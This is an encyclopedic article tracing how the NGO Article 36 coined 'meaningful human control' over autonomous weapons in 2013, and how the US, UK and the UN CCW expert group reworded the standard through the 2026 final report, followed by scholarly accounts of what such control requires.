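# Article 36 and the origin of "meaningful human control" as a weapons standard

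## How Article 36 introduced the phrase and what it asked for

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets on their own. The British non-governmental organisation Article 36 proposed it in April 2013. For each individual attack, the standard would require humans to have enough information, take enough action and bear enough accountability to be truly in control. It would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in this way.

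An armed drone such as the British Reaper falls outside the definition because its crew chooses the target and releases the missile. The parts of an autonomous weapon do not have to be in one machine. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, describes a computer that uses information from a surveillance drone to direct a strike by a weapon somewhere else, with no person intervening.

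International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, applies to these weapons as to any others. Its rule of distinction confines attacks to military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful. All three rules appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

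Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces the article's text in its casebook. Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes founded their organisation in 2011 and named it after that provision, according to UIA's yearbook entry *Article 36*. Much of their later argument concerns what a weapons reviewer would need to know.

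States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they attach protocols on particular weapons. They used one such protocol to ban blinding lasers before any army had deployed them. The CCW had 125 member states when it held its second meeting on autonomous weapons in 2015, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Members generally decide by consensus, so a single determined objector can delay the others.

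### A pledge and a doctrine note

No other NGO had demanded an international ban on autonomous weapons before Article 36 did so in March 2012, according to the organisation's own *Killer robots debate gets serious*. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, had pressed for something similar since 2009. In October 2012 several NGOs met in New York and agreed to campaign together. The idea of a positive duty of control came a few months later, prompted by two British statements.

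The first was the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a "joint doctrine note" written to prompt debate. The note described a drone that watches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who attacks only if the available information supports the belief that the attack is lawful. It said that letting the aircraft "fire a weapon based solely on its own sensors" would be "only a small technical step" further. This would be "entirely legal" if someone could show that the controlling system appropriately assessed military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and that it satisfied the rules of engagement. The note added that testing such a system would be slow and extremely expensive, and that proportionality and distinction would cause particular difficulty. Drone Wars UK (2011), which monitors military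 drones, highlighted the passage in April 2011.

The second statement came from Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, in the House of Lords on 26 March 2013, and is recorded in *Armed Forces* (2013) in Hansard, the official parliamentary record. Astor said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, though a few naval defensive systems could run in automatic mode with personnel setting the parameters. Another peer then asked whether autonomy had considerable merit for close-range defence against missiles, aircraft and torpedoes. Astor distinguished automatic systems, which react to a few stimuli in the same way each time, from autonomous ones, whose results people might not be able to predict in detail. He then promised that the operation of weapons "will always—always—be under human control", although the question had been about close-range defences, the weapons over which human control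 is hardest to keep.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published four weeks later, compared the promise with the doctrine note and concluded that British policy was confused. The charge of contradiction is weaker than it looks, because a government can promise never to do something it believes is legal. A joint doctrine note also does not go through the rigorous staffing of formal doctrine, as the retired group captain Ian Shields explained in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, and the UK Ministry of Defence later withdrew and replaced this one. The paper's criticism of the promise itself was stronger.

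### Why "human control" needed a qualifier

Nobody expects a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a person setting some parameters of its mission. Article 36 reasoned that if setting parameters counts as human control, a promise of human control rules out nothing and would permit the sensor-only attack in the doctrine note. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), the press release issued with the paper on 23 April, described how a government could use this loophole by defining control as a human order to deploy the system, which would then find and attack individual targets by itself.

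Article 36 added the word "meaningful" and set out three minimum requirements for it, leaving room for more. First, the operator and others who plan the attack need adequate knowledge of the target area, the reasons for proposing any specific object as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting. Second, a human operator must take a positive step to initiate the attack, which would seem to exclude a system that fires unless somebody vetoes it. Third, the people who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

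The full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". An individual attack may include several target objects, so the standard does not require a fresh decision for every vehicle in a column. But Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a system undertakes multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration of target, context and effects. In a briefing for the first CCW meeting on the subject, Article 36 (2014) gave the legal reason for this focus, which is that commanders must make the judgments IHL requires of them about individual attacks.

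This position rests on a view of what IHL is. The doctrine note had described proportionality and distinction as problems "difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 objected to the idea that they have solutions. Proportionality requires a commander to balance civilian harm against military advantage, but no formula determines when the harm becomes excessive, and lawyers and states disagree about what belongs on each side and how to treat uncertainty, so somebody has to make a moral judgment. Article 36 also argued that the law gets its authority from people who could violate it and repeatedly choose to comply. A machine that can only comply makes no such choice, and hardly anyone would want to field a machine free to break the rules.

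This argument has held up partly because it does not depend on any forecast of what computers will be able to do. It supports the conclusion that a person must judge, but it does not establish how close to the moment of firing that judgment must be. A commander who releases a weapon into a small, well-understood area, for example, has exercised some judgment. Article 36 asked for a treaty because, as it conceded, existing rules neither explicitly prohibited fully autonomous weapons nor explicitly required meaningful human control over each attack.

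### Weapons already in service

By 2013, some weapons already made the final choice of target. The April paper cited Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that shoots at incoming missiles, and SMArt 155, an artillery munition with its own sensors. Article 36 explained how SMArt 155 works in its November memorandum. A commander positions a search area shortly before launch. Once released, the munition scans that area for an object that matches set parameters, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine. It strikes the first match, and the commander has no say after launch over which object that will be.

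The commander exercises any control over these weapons beforehand, by understanding what the sensor responds to and by limiting where and for how long it operates. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander can be expected to know what else there might match the target profile. But heat and shape are only "proxy indicators" of a lawful target. Article 36 warned that a tractor, lorry or school bus might also fit the profile, and complained in 2014 that neither manufacturers nor states had published which civilian objects these weapons could misidentify as targets.

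The 2014 briefing added the case of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. Its radar seeker compares what it detects with a stored target signature, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no match. Operators can program it to start searching only at a given point, or to accept targets only inside a designated box. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan still required a person to monitor the engagement until impact, and the missile was given additional mechanisms that let a person oversee the final target selection. The military had decided that limits of space and time were not enough in a complicated setting, although no treaty required it to do more.

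Article 36 never explicitly said whether SMArt 155 meets its standard. On a strict reading, the weapon fails the information requirement, since at launch nobody can give the reason for attacking any specific object. The April paper only reported that others argue such weapons are lawful on the basis of sensor knowledge and limits on context, and it criticised the Ministry of Defence for giving no guidance on where those limits should lie. Other weapons raise the same difficulty. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the CCW in May 2014.

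### The papers of 2016

The fullest statement of the idea came in two papers for the CCW meeting of April 2016. Moyes wrote one for Article 36, and Heather Roff and Moyes wrote the other, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Both base the standard on two premises. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly considered unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Article 36 had used the button example since 2013, describing an operator who presses it each time a light comes on and knows nothing else. Together, the premises mean that some human control is necessary and that having a person in the sequence is not enough to provide it.

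Four key elements replaced the earlier three requirements. The new element is that the technology should be predictable, reliable (including in how it fails) and transparent enough for the people who use it in practice to understand. The other three are that the user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use; that humans must exercise timely judgment and action, with the potential for timely intervention; and that accountability to a certain standard must extend beyond the commander to the organisations that produce the weapon and the information.

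Moyes drew a rule of thumb from these. In environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less predictability and so less control, because people and vehicles enter and leave and the commander's intentions may change. Where complexity differs, a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

Roff and Moyes divide control into three stages. Before a conflict, it is exercised through design, development, acquisition and training. During an attack, it depends on a commander who weighs how a given weapon is expected to behave in a given place against the risk of unwanted outcomes. Afterwards, it consists of holding people responsible. The first and third stages support the second but cannot replace it. A general who approves a campaign does not thereby control the attacks within it, because the legal duty falls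 at the tactical level.

The same paper is more permissive about intervention than the 2013 text. It still requires a person to initiate the use of the technology while the information behind the decision remains relevant. But it accepts that some systems will run faster than people can, that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human". At the fastest speeds only a machine could intervene, so a person could exercise control only through the initial decision to use the technology.

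In the 2016 papers, Article 36 also saw the stretching of the word "attack" as the main danger. Moyes read the articles of Additional Protocol I together: an attack must be directed at a specific military objective (Article 51), the objective must offer a military advantage in the circumstances at the time (Article 52), and those who plan or decide upon the attack must verify the objective and be able to call the attack off (Article 57). Because these rules address human beings, Moyes concluded that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. But the law does not specify how large an attack can be. If a weapon hunts a group of fighting vehicles within a bounded area that the commander knows, it seems fair to call that one attack. If the vehicles are spread over an increasingly wide area, at some point the commander knows too little to make a legal assessment.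 Moyes admitted that the law alone does not determine where that point lies, and that listing the elements of control does not immediately do so either. A state could therefore accept the whole standard and still avoid its restrictions by calling a week-long operation a single attack.

### The charge of vagueness and the British reply

Article 36 deliberately left open what the phrase required. According to Moyes, it wanted to structure a debate that states would have to finish, and it used "meaningful" mainly to show that the necessary form of control still had to be defined. Moyes preferred the word because it is broad, whereas "appropriate" ties the standard to context and "effective" or "sufficient" tie it to outcomes. He also preferred it because it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. Article 36 did not insist on the word, and in 2014 it had listed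 "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as terms for the same or similar concepts.

Several states called the concept vague. Nash replied at the CCW in November 2015 that some of the same governments had also declared that their weapons would always be under human control, and that they ought to be able to explain how (remarks collected in Article 36's *An urgent priority for humanity*, 2015). Moyes added that any other adjective would be just as vague until states had worked out the elements of human control. UNIDIR noted that IHL already contains undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". These are good replies to a state that accepts the principle but dislikes the adjective. They are less useful to a weapons reviewer who has to pass or fail a particular system, and they do not answer a state that wants no new rule.

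Britain was in that last position. It told the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013 that existing rules were sufficient. Nash called this "meaningless and even disingenuous" in Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots*, because there had been no parliamentary or public debate. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, made the British case in the Commons on 17 June (Hansard 2013). He argued that the Geneva Conventions and their protocols were robust enough. He also agreed with a critic that robots would not meet the requirements of IHL, and concluded that the law itself should prevent their development. Asked how existing automatic weapons differed, Burt replied that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". A ship's missile defence needs nobody to press a button each second. Burt confined the point to such automatic systems, but it relies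 on the same minimal notion of control that Article 36 had found insufficient in April.

Burt then reserved the right to develop and use technology as it evolves, in accordance with international law. That reservation has a purpose only if a future machine might comply with the law, as the doctrine note had suggested.

Article 36 based its answer on the provision it is named after. *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots* points out that if British policy demands human control, the officials who review new weapons must have some definition of how much is enough, because without one they could not tell whether a weapon complies. Article 36 asked the government to publish that definition. In a written answer in November 2014, Astor called meaningful human control "an emergent concept" (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2014). He also gave an assurance that in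 British operations a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons. Article 36 discusses his answer in *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*. Astor's description of British practice comes much closer to the standard than Burt's parameters do, but it did not bind any future government.

### Who used the phrase first, and who took it up

The phrase "human control", without "meaningful", is older than Article 36's paper. UNIDIR found it in a 2010 statement by experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. UNIDIR credits Article 36 with the full phrase and cites its April 2013 paper. Article 36 also says it coined the phrase. Gizmodo repeated that claim in 2016 but traced the term to a memo for CCW delegates, which would be the later document of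 November 2013. UNIDIR's attribution is not wholly independent, since Moyes took part in the expert meeting behind its report. April 2013 is the earliest use that any of these sources identifies, but none of them describes a systematic search of earlier writing.

Others quickly adopted the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2013) told CCW delegates in November that there should always be meaningful human control "over targeting and kill decisions". In April 2014, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, spoke of humans retaining meaningful control over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack. At the first CCW meeting, in May, many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, and others wanted it developed further. But an American official told the Arms Control Association that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading".

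UNIDIR observed in 2014 that people were already dropping "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which left it unclear whether they meant control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each use of force. After the April 2015 meeting, Article 36 reported in *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) that no state had defended weapons without human control, and that "human control" or "human judgement" had been the main point of convergence. By April 2016, according to Gizmodo, more than 30 states had addressed human control in their CCW statements, usually describing it as "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective". States widely agreed on the need for human control, but agreed less on applying it to individual attacks, which had been central to Article 36's case.

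The organisation has since extended its concern to software that proposes targets for people to approve. In March, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. As with the fire button, the worry is that a person formally decides but relies on a machine's suggestion and evaluates it little. Some states argue that such systems could protect civilians better. Guyot and Moyes replied that the pattern so far had been more attacks, with little human assessment of them. They also urged states to move to negotiating a legal instrument on autonomous weapons themselves at the CCW's Review Conference later in the year.

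## Rival wordings in Washington, London and the UN talks

By April 2018, virtually every state in the CCW talks held that people must keep control over the use of force, as Human Rights Watch (2018) told the meeting. Most spoke of "control" and a few of "intervention" or "judgment", a difference that matters when someone has to decide whether to approve a weapon.

A loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, makes a good test. A unit launches it into an area, where it circles for hours until its sensor picks up a radar signal, then dives at the source and explodes. Israel's Harpy works roughly like this. The commander knows what sort of object the munition will hit, but not which one or when.

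Article 36's standard is hard for this weapon to meet. A commander who has located an air-defence radar in empty desert, and sends the munition there for twenty minutes, can explain why that object is a target. If the munition searches a wide area for several hours, nobody can, because the signal may come from an airport or a ship, or the air-defence unit may have parked beside a hospital since the launch. A radio link would provide the potential for timely intervention that Article 36 (2016) lists among the key elements of meaningful human control, but the operator would also have to know what surrounds the radar. The same paper suggested defining "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as weapons with some autonomy that lack the necessary human control. The American, British and UN wordings all start instead with what the machine can do and cover the human role afterwards.

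### Washington: judgment over the use of force

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify when they must exercise that judgment or require a separate judgment for each target. It binds the department and the armed services, but it is not a statute, so the executive can rewrite it without Congress.

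The directive bans no class of autonomous weapon and relies on review by senior officials. Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, chiefly defensive systems that an operator supervises, that target objects rather than people, and that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attack. The 2023 version also exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

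The loitering munition searches for targets, so it is not exempt from review. Reviewers would ask whether it can finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and whether it will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. A munition with a fixed search area, a timer and a well-tested sensor could plausibly pass, with human judgment exercised in the decision to launch it there.

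American officials argued for "judgment" in a 2018 working paper for the CCW. They said that an operator who controls every function of a weapon may still exercise hardly any judgment if they approve each recommended strike by reflex, and that automation can sometimes carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual control. Article 36 had used nearly the same example as the first point, a person pressing a "fire" button, to argue for meaningful human control. The American objection is stronger against a definition of control as manual operation than against Article 36's definition, which already includes information and timely judgment. The larger difference is in what the person judges. The American phrase "the use of force" can cover a whole mission, which Article 36's narrower "individual attacks" does not allow.

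The United States was more specific at the Group of Governmental Experts' last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software, the US delegation named three measures that the law on attacks always requires: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. The delegation would require states to be able to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement only "to the extent feasible", so a munition could fly without a radio link if jamming made one impractical.

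In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive, but the Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), in which the Indian news agency IANS summarizes reporting by *The Washington Post*.

### London: involvement that fits the context

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement spans the weapon's whole life, so designers and testers can contribute to it as well as commanders. People may supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating parameters beforehand. The ministry has to follow the policy, but a later government can replace it.

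The 2022 policy thus allows Burt's argument about parameters, which he had applied only to automatic defences, to be used for any weapon. The policy is consistent with Astor's 2013 promise only if that argument is accepted, and it is inconsistent with his 2014 assurance about assessing every target. The person who programs the radar-hunting munition is certainly involved, but nobody assesses the radar it hits. The munition would comply with the policy if its parameters suited the setting, but the policy does not specify how large an area or how many hours would be unsuitable.

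In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapon systems, partly so that Britain could make meaningful policy about them. The government had told the committee that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international discussions, and it did not change its position. The ministry had a better argument against requiring real-time supervision, which it thought could unnecessarily limit a weapon's performance.

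British delegates took that argument further at the 2026 session. They told the Group that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls on an armed force. The judgment that applies the law has to remain human, they said, and "measures of control" over people and machines put that judgment into effect. This is close to the American position. Sri Lanka, commenting on the UN draft, objected that militaries could invoke operational context to lower the threshold of control whenever fighting became fast and confused. The objection applies equally to the British wording, which states no minimum level of control.

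### The UN compromise of December 2025

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, combined the rival nouns "judgement" and "control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) comply with international law. The wording no longer included "meaningful". Belgium later reminded the Group that this phrase was already a concession by the many states that had wanted "meaningful human control".

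Pakistan explained the terms "judgment" and "control" to the Group in September 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21. In Pakistan's account, judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack.

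The rolling text attached five measures, which states "should" use among others:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethics;
- make sure those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously;
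- prevent the system from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning;
- ensure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

None of this was binding. The Group's consensus was provisional, and its mandate was to draft elements of an instrument without deciding what kind of instrument. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) pointed out that the text asked states to ensure judgment and control but did not prohibit systems that inherently lack them. Human Rights Watch cared more about getting that prohibition than about which term was used.

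Even so, of the official wordings, this one placed the strictest limits on the loitering munition. The last measure would rule out a licence to attack "any radar", and the unit would have to program the sensor for military radars. The unit would also have to set limits on area and hours, though the text gave no figures, and the munition would not be allowed to widen its own search. A commander who met all these requirements could still launch without knowing which radar the munition would hit.

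### What the final week removed

The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC complained that the July draft had dropped a safeguard confining these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can stop being targets. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time but is carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes.

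Hankyoreh 21 compared the chair's rolling text of 5 June with the final report and found more deletions. The main ones, with the arguments that delegations made over them, were these:

| Provision | Objections | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use where the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Israel: the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, not foresight of the weapon's own effects. United States: it duplicates the general duty to use these weapons lawfully. | Austria: it reflects existing law, and no delegation had challenged it before. |
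| Adequate predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Russia, India and Israel: the meaning of terms such as traceability is unclear. Türkiye: absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems. | University of Nottingham: engineers already use these terms, and definitions exist. Pakistan: nobody is asking for absolute predictability. Italy: traceability and explainability help prevent unintended engagements. |
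| No manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer of systems that cannot comply with IHL | Some states: "shall" is treaty language. | Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, and Brazil expected future work to resolve it. |
| No substantial change to target or mission parameters without a human | Israel: lawful updates can happen within preset limits. China: the clause might imply constant human control. | Belgium wanted it tighter, so that an employee of the manufacturer could not approve the change. |
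| Limit on the number of autonomous engagements | "Scale of operation" already covers it. | Norway: making a human reauthorise the weapon after a set number is a practical way to keep it to the commander's intent. |

The report also no longer included a review of changes to the targeting functions of existing weapons. According to IANS, *The Washington Post* attributed much of the weakening to American and Russian diplomats, who spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the last day. The newspaper based its account on documents and three people familiar with the talks. It said the two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. The nearest clause in the December text was milder and called for a human assessment of legal obligations.

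Besides the cuts made by Washington and Moscow, the chair himself removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he told delegates that some would not accept "shall" and that "should" risked watering down obligations they already had. Earlier that week, his suggested text had also omitted the number of engagements. The clause on mission parameters was apparently removed very late, since the United Nations transcript for 4 September shows Türkiye still recording its interpretation of such a clause a few hours before the adoption.

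### "Control and human judgement"

The June text had "human judgement and control". In the final report this became "control and human judgement", which leaves "control" without an adjective.

Israel had asked for the change. It argued that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, suggests continuous human control over the weapon's operation, whereas people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain supported the new order because it better described how states control their forces. Australia said that neither term is a legal obligation in its own right, and that both are means of complying with IHL.

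Pakistan replied that people take every measure of control, since they draw the perimeter, limit the duration and set the target profile. It argued that writing "human" before only one of the nouns would suggest that a machine might control itself. Finland, which accepted the chair's wording, lent this concern some support when it told the same meeting that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack after human intervention had become impossible. Sri Lanka wanted judgment first for a different reason. It argued that war-crimes liability depends on a person's intent and knowledge, which are hard to establish if control becomes a technical function.

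A less prominent dispute, over timing, matters more for the munition. The chair had proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack will be lawful. Norway feared this wording would mean that one determination before activation was always enough, although Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care and so, at times, a fresh assessment. Pakistan thought the determination could become a substitute for control, because a state might decide in good faith that its weapon will behave lawfully but have no means of restraining it. Israel found the same wording too demanding, since it might require a human determination for each use.

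Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore and Finland objected that this implied constant control, or a power to intervene at any moment. Norway understood it more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgment at some point, somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Even Norway's reading is demanding for a munition that circles for six hours over a changing area.

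In den Bosch presented the result to the Review Conference's preparatory committee the following week. In the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he describes a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", the formula the Americans had suggested. IANS reports that Human Rights Watch described the legal framework even more narrowly, as reduced to international humanitarian law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

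### The four wordings and one munition

The report's characterisation of these weapons covers any combination of components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention, as quoted in the lawyer Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The components can include sensors in a loose network, and Sari notes that equipment that merely might feed information to the weapon could therefore need legal review. Before adoption, the chair added the understanding that a weapon remains within the characterisation if people give it a class of targets and it selects the object. By contrast, a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A munition that searches for any emitting radar is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon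 in the Group's sense, but one that a unit sends against a particular battery it has already found may not be. Article 36 would draw roughly the same line between an individual attack and an open-ended search.

All four wordings would bar a commander from releasing the munition over a city without knowing what its sensor responds to, but none requires a person to steer it or press a button at the moment of impact. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty, told the Group that IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

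The wordings lead to different results for a munition that has a reliable sensor, a fixed search area and several hours of fuel. Article 36 would ask why this radar is a target now, and the commander could not answer. Under the American directive, the commander's judgment at launch can be enough, once senior officials have approved the weapon. Britain can accept well-chosen parameters. The December text would have confined the munition to military radars and required its users to limit the search, but it too would have let the munition choose among them. Under the September report, the commander must still comply with IHL but has fewer specific instructions on how to do it.

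For this weapon, deleting the limits changes a good deal more than the order of the two nouns, which has almost no effect. That supports Human Rights Watch's view that the substance matters more than the term.

### What the Review Conference had to decide

The Group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the Group's work should continue. In practice, the choice was between a mandate to negotiate and one to continue discussions.

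Austria regretted the late deletions but wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol, and said another round of deliberation would settle nothing. The ICRC had called for negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the text fell short of the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation. Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion, saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and said each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye had said on the day of adoption that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Britain and China asked for a mandate that could command wide agreement, but did not say it should be a mandate to negotiate. Because the decision required consensus, Austria's proposal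 needed Russia and Türkiye to agree.

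## What makes human control meaningful: the main scholarly accounts

No official wording specifies how much a commander must know before releasing a weapon that will find its own target, or whether anyone must be able to stop it afterwards. Scholars have proposed answers since 2014, some starting from the weapons that armed forces already use and others from psychology or the philosophy of responsibility. They disagree most about whether a person must still be in control when the weapon attacks.

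### Informed decisions about weapons nobody can recall

In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed minimum conditions for meaningful human control. A commander must fully understand the target area and what is happening there, and must be able to respond if anything has changed since the attack was planned. The commander must also have time to deliberate about the target and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

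In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Horowitz and Scharre (2015) objected that such control has rarely if ever existed in war. Soldiers have attacked without a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and they could not call back a rock after throwing it. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to find it, and another computer then steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition cannot show what is new about autonomous weapons if existing weapons also fail to meet it.

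Their own definition lists three things that accepted uses of force have in common. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Testing, good design and proper training give operators effective control over the weapon's use. A missile that nobody can recall after launch can meet all three conditions, because a trained user knows beforehand how it will behave and what its limits are. The definition also doesn't require any one person to have all the relevant information. A pilot may rely on the staff officers and lawyers who approved a target, and who are responsible for that part of the decision.

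This definition works better as a description of present practice than as a standard for future weapons. CNAS (2015) told the CCW in April that these concepts helped explain control over non-autonomous weapons, and took no position on whether states should adopt meaningful human control. The catapult comparison also leaves out timing. People aim a catapult before they release it and the stone lands within seconds, but an autonomous weapon may select its target long after release, when the information behind the decision is out of date. The definition sets no limit on how old that information may be.

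### Existing law as a floor

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Crootof found nearly as many interpretations of the phrase as writers on the subject. One state might require a person to approve each action, another might accept a power of veto, and a third might consider the original programming enough. Crootof thought Horowitz and Scharre's definition would only shift the argument to what "informed", "sufficient" and "proper" mean.

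Crootof saw some advantage in this vagueness. States already accept a ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, without agreeing on which weapons those are. Campaigners argued that the ban covered anti-personnel landmines, and the United States replied that self-deactivating mines could be lawful. States could likewise accept a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and settle through practice which weapons it covers.

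But Crootof would limit how far interpretation can go by treating the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions as a floor, so that no definition of control puts civilians or soldiers at greater risk. Suppose a commander can attack with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The bomber brings a person closer to the target, but the munition may be more accurate and need less force. Requiring the bomber because it involves more human control could lead to more deaths on both sides. The floor therefore rules out some strict definitions, but it does not establish how much control is enough. Article 36 would also dispute where the floor lies, since it reads the same rules as requiring a person's judgment.

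Crootof also doubted that meaningful human control would close the "accountability gap", in which a serious violation occurs and nobody is criminally liable. A well-tested weapon deployed by a well-trained operator on good information might still do something unforeseen. International criminal law requires a wilful act, and in such a case nobody would have committed one. Crootof proposed a regime of "war torts", under which states would answer for such harm and compensate the victims.

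### Five levels of supervision

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a paper for the CCW, started from how people think. Fast, automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. Someone watching farm workers load rakes onto a truck may see fighters loading rifles. A man firing a gun may look hostile until the observer notices the wolf among his goats. Slow, deliberate reasoning can correct these mistakes, but it needs time and attention. Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, distinguished five levels of human control:

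1. A person deliberates about a target before initiating any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and accepts level 2 if the operator has enough time and attention to deliberate. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. Level 4 adds time pressure and lets the attack go ahead unless somebody objects, which undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. At level 5, the machine chooses the target and uses force on its own.

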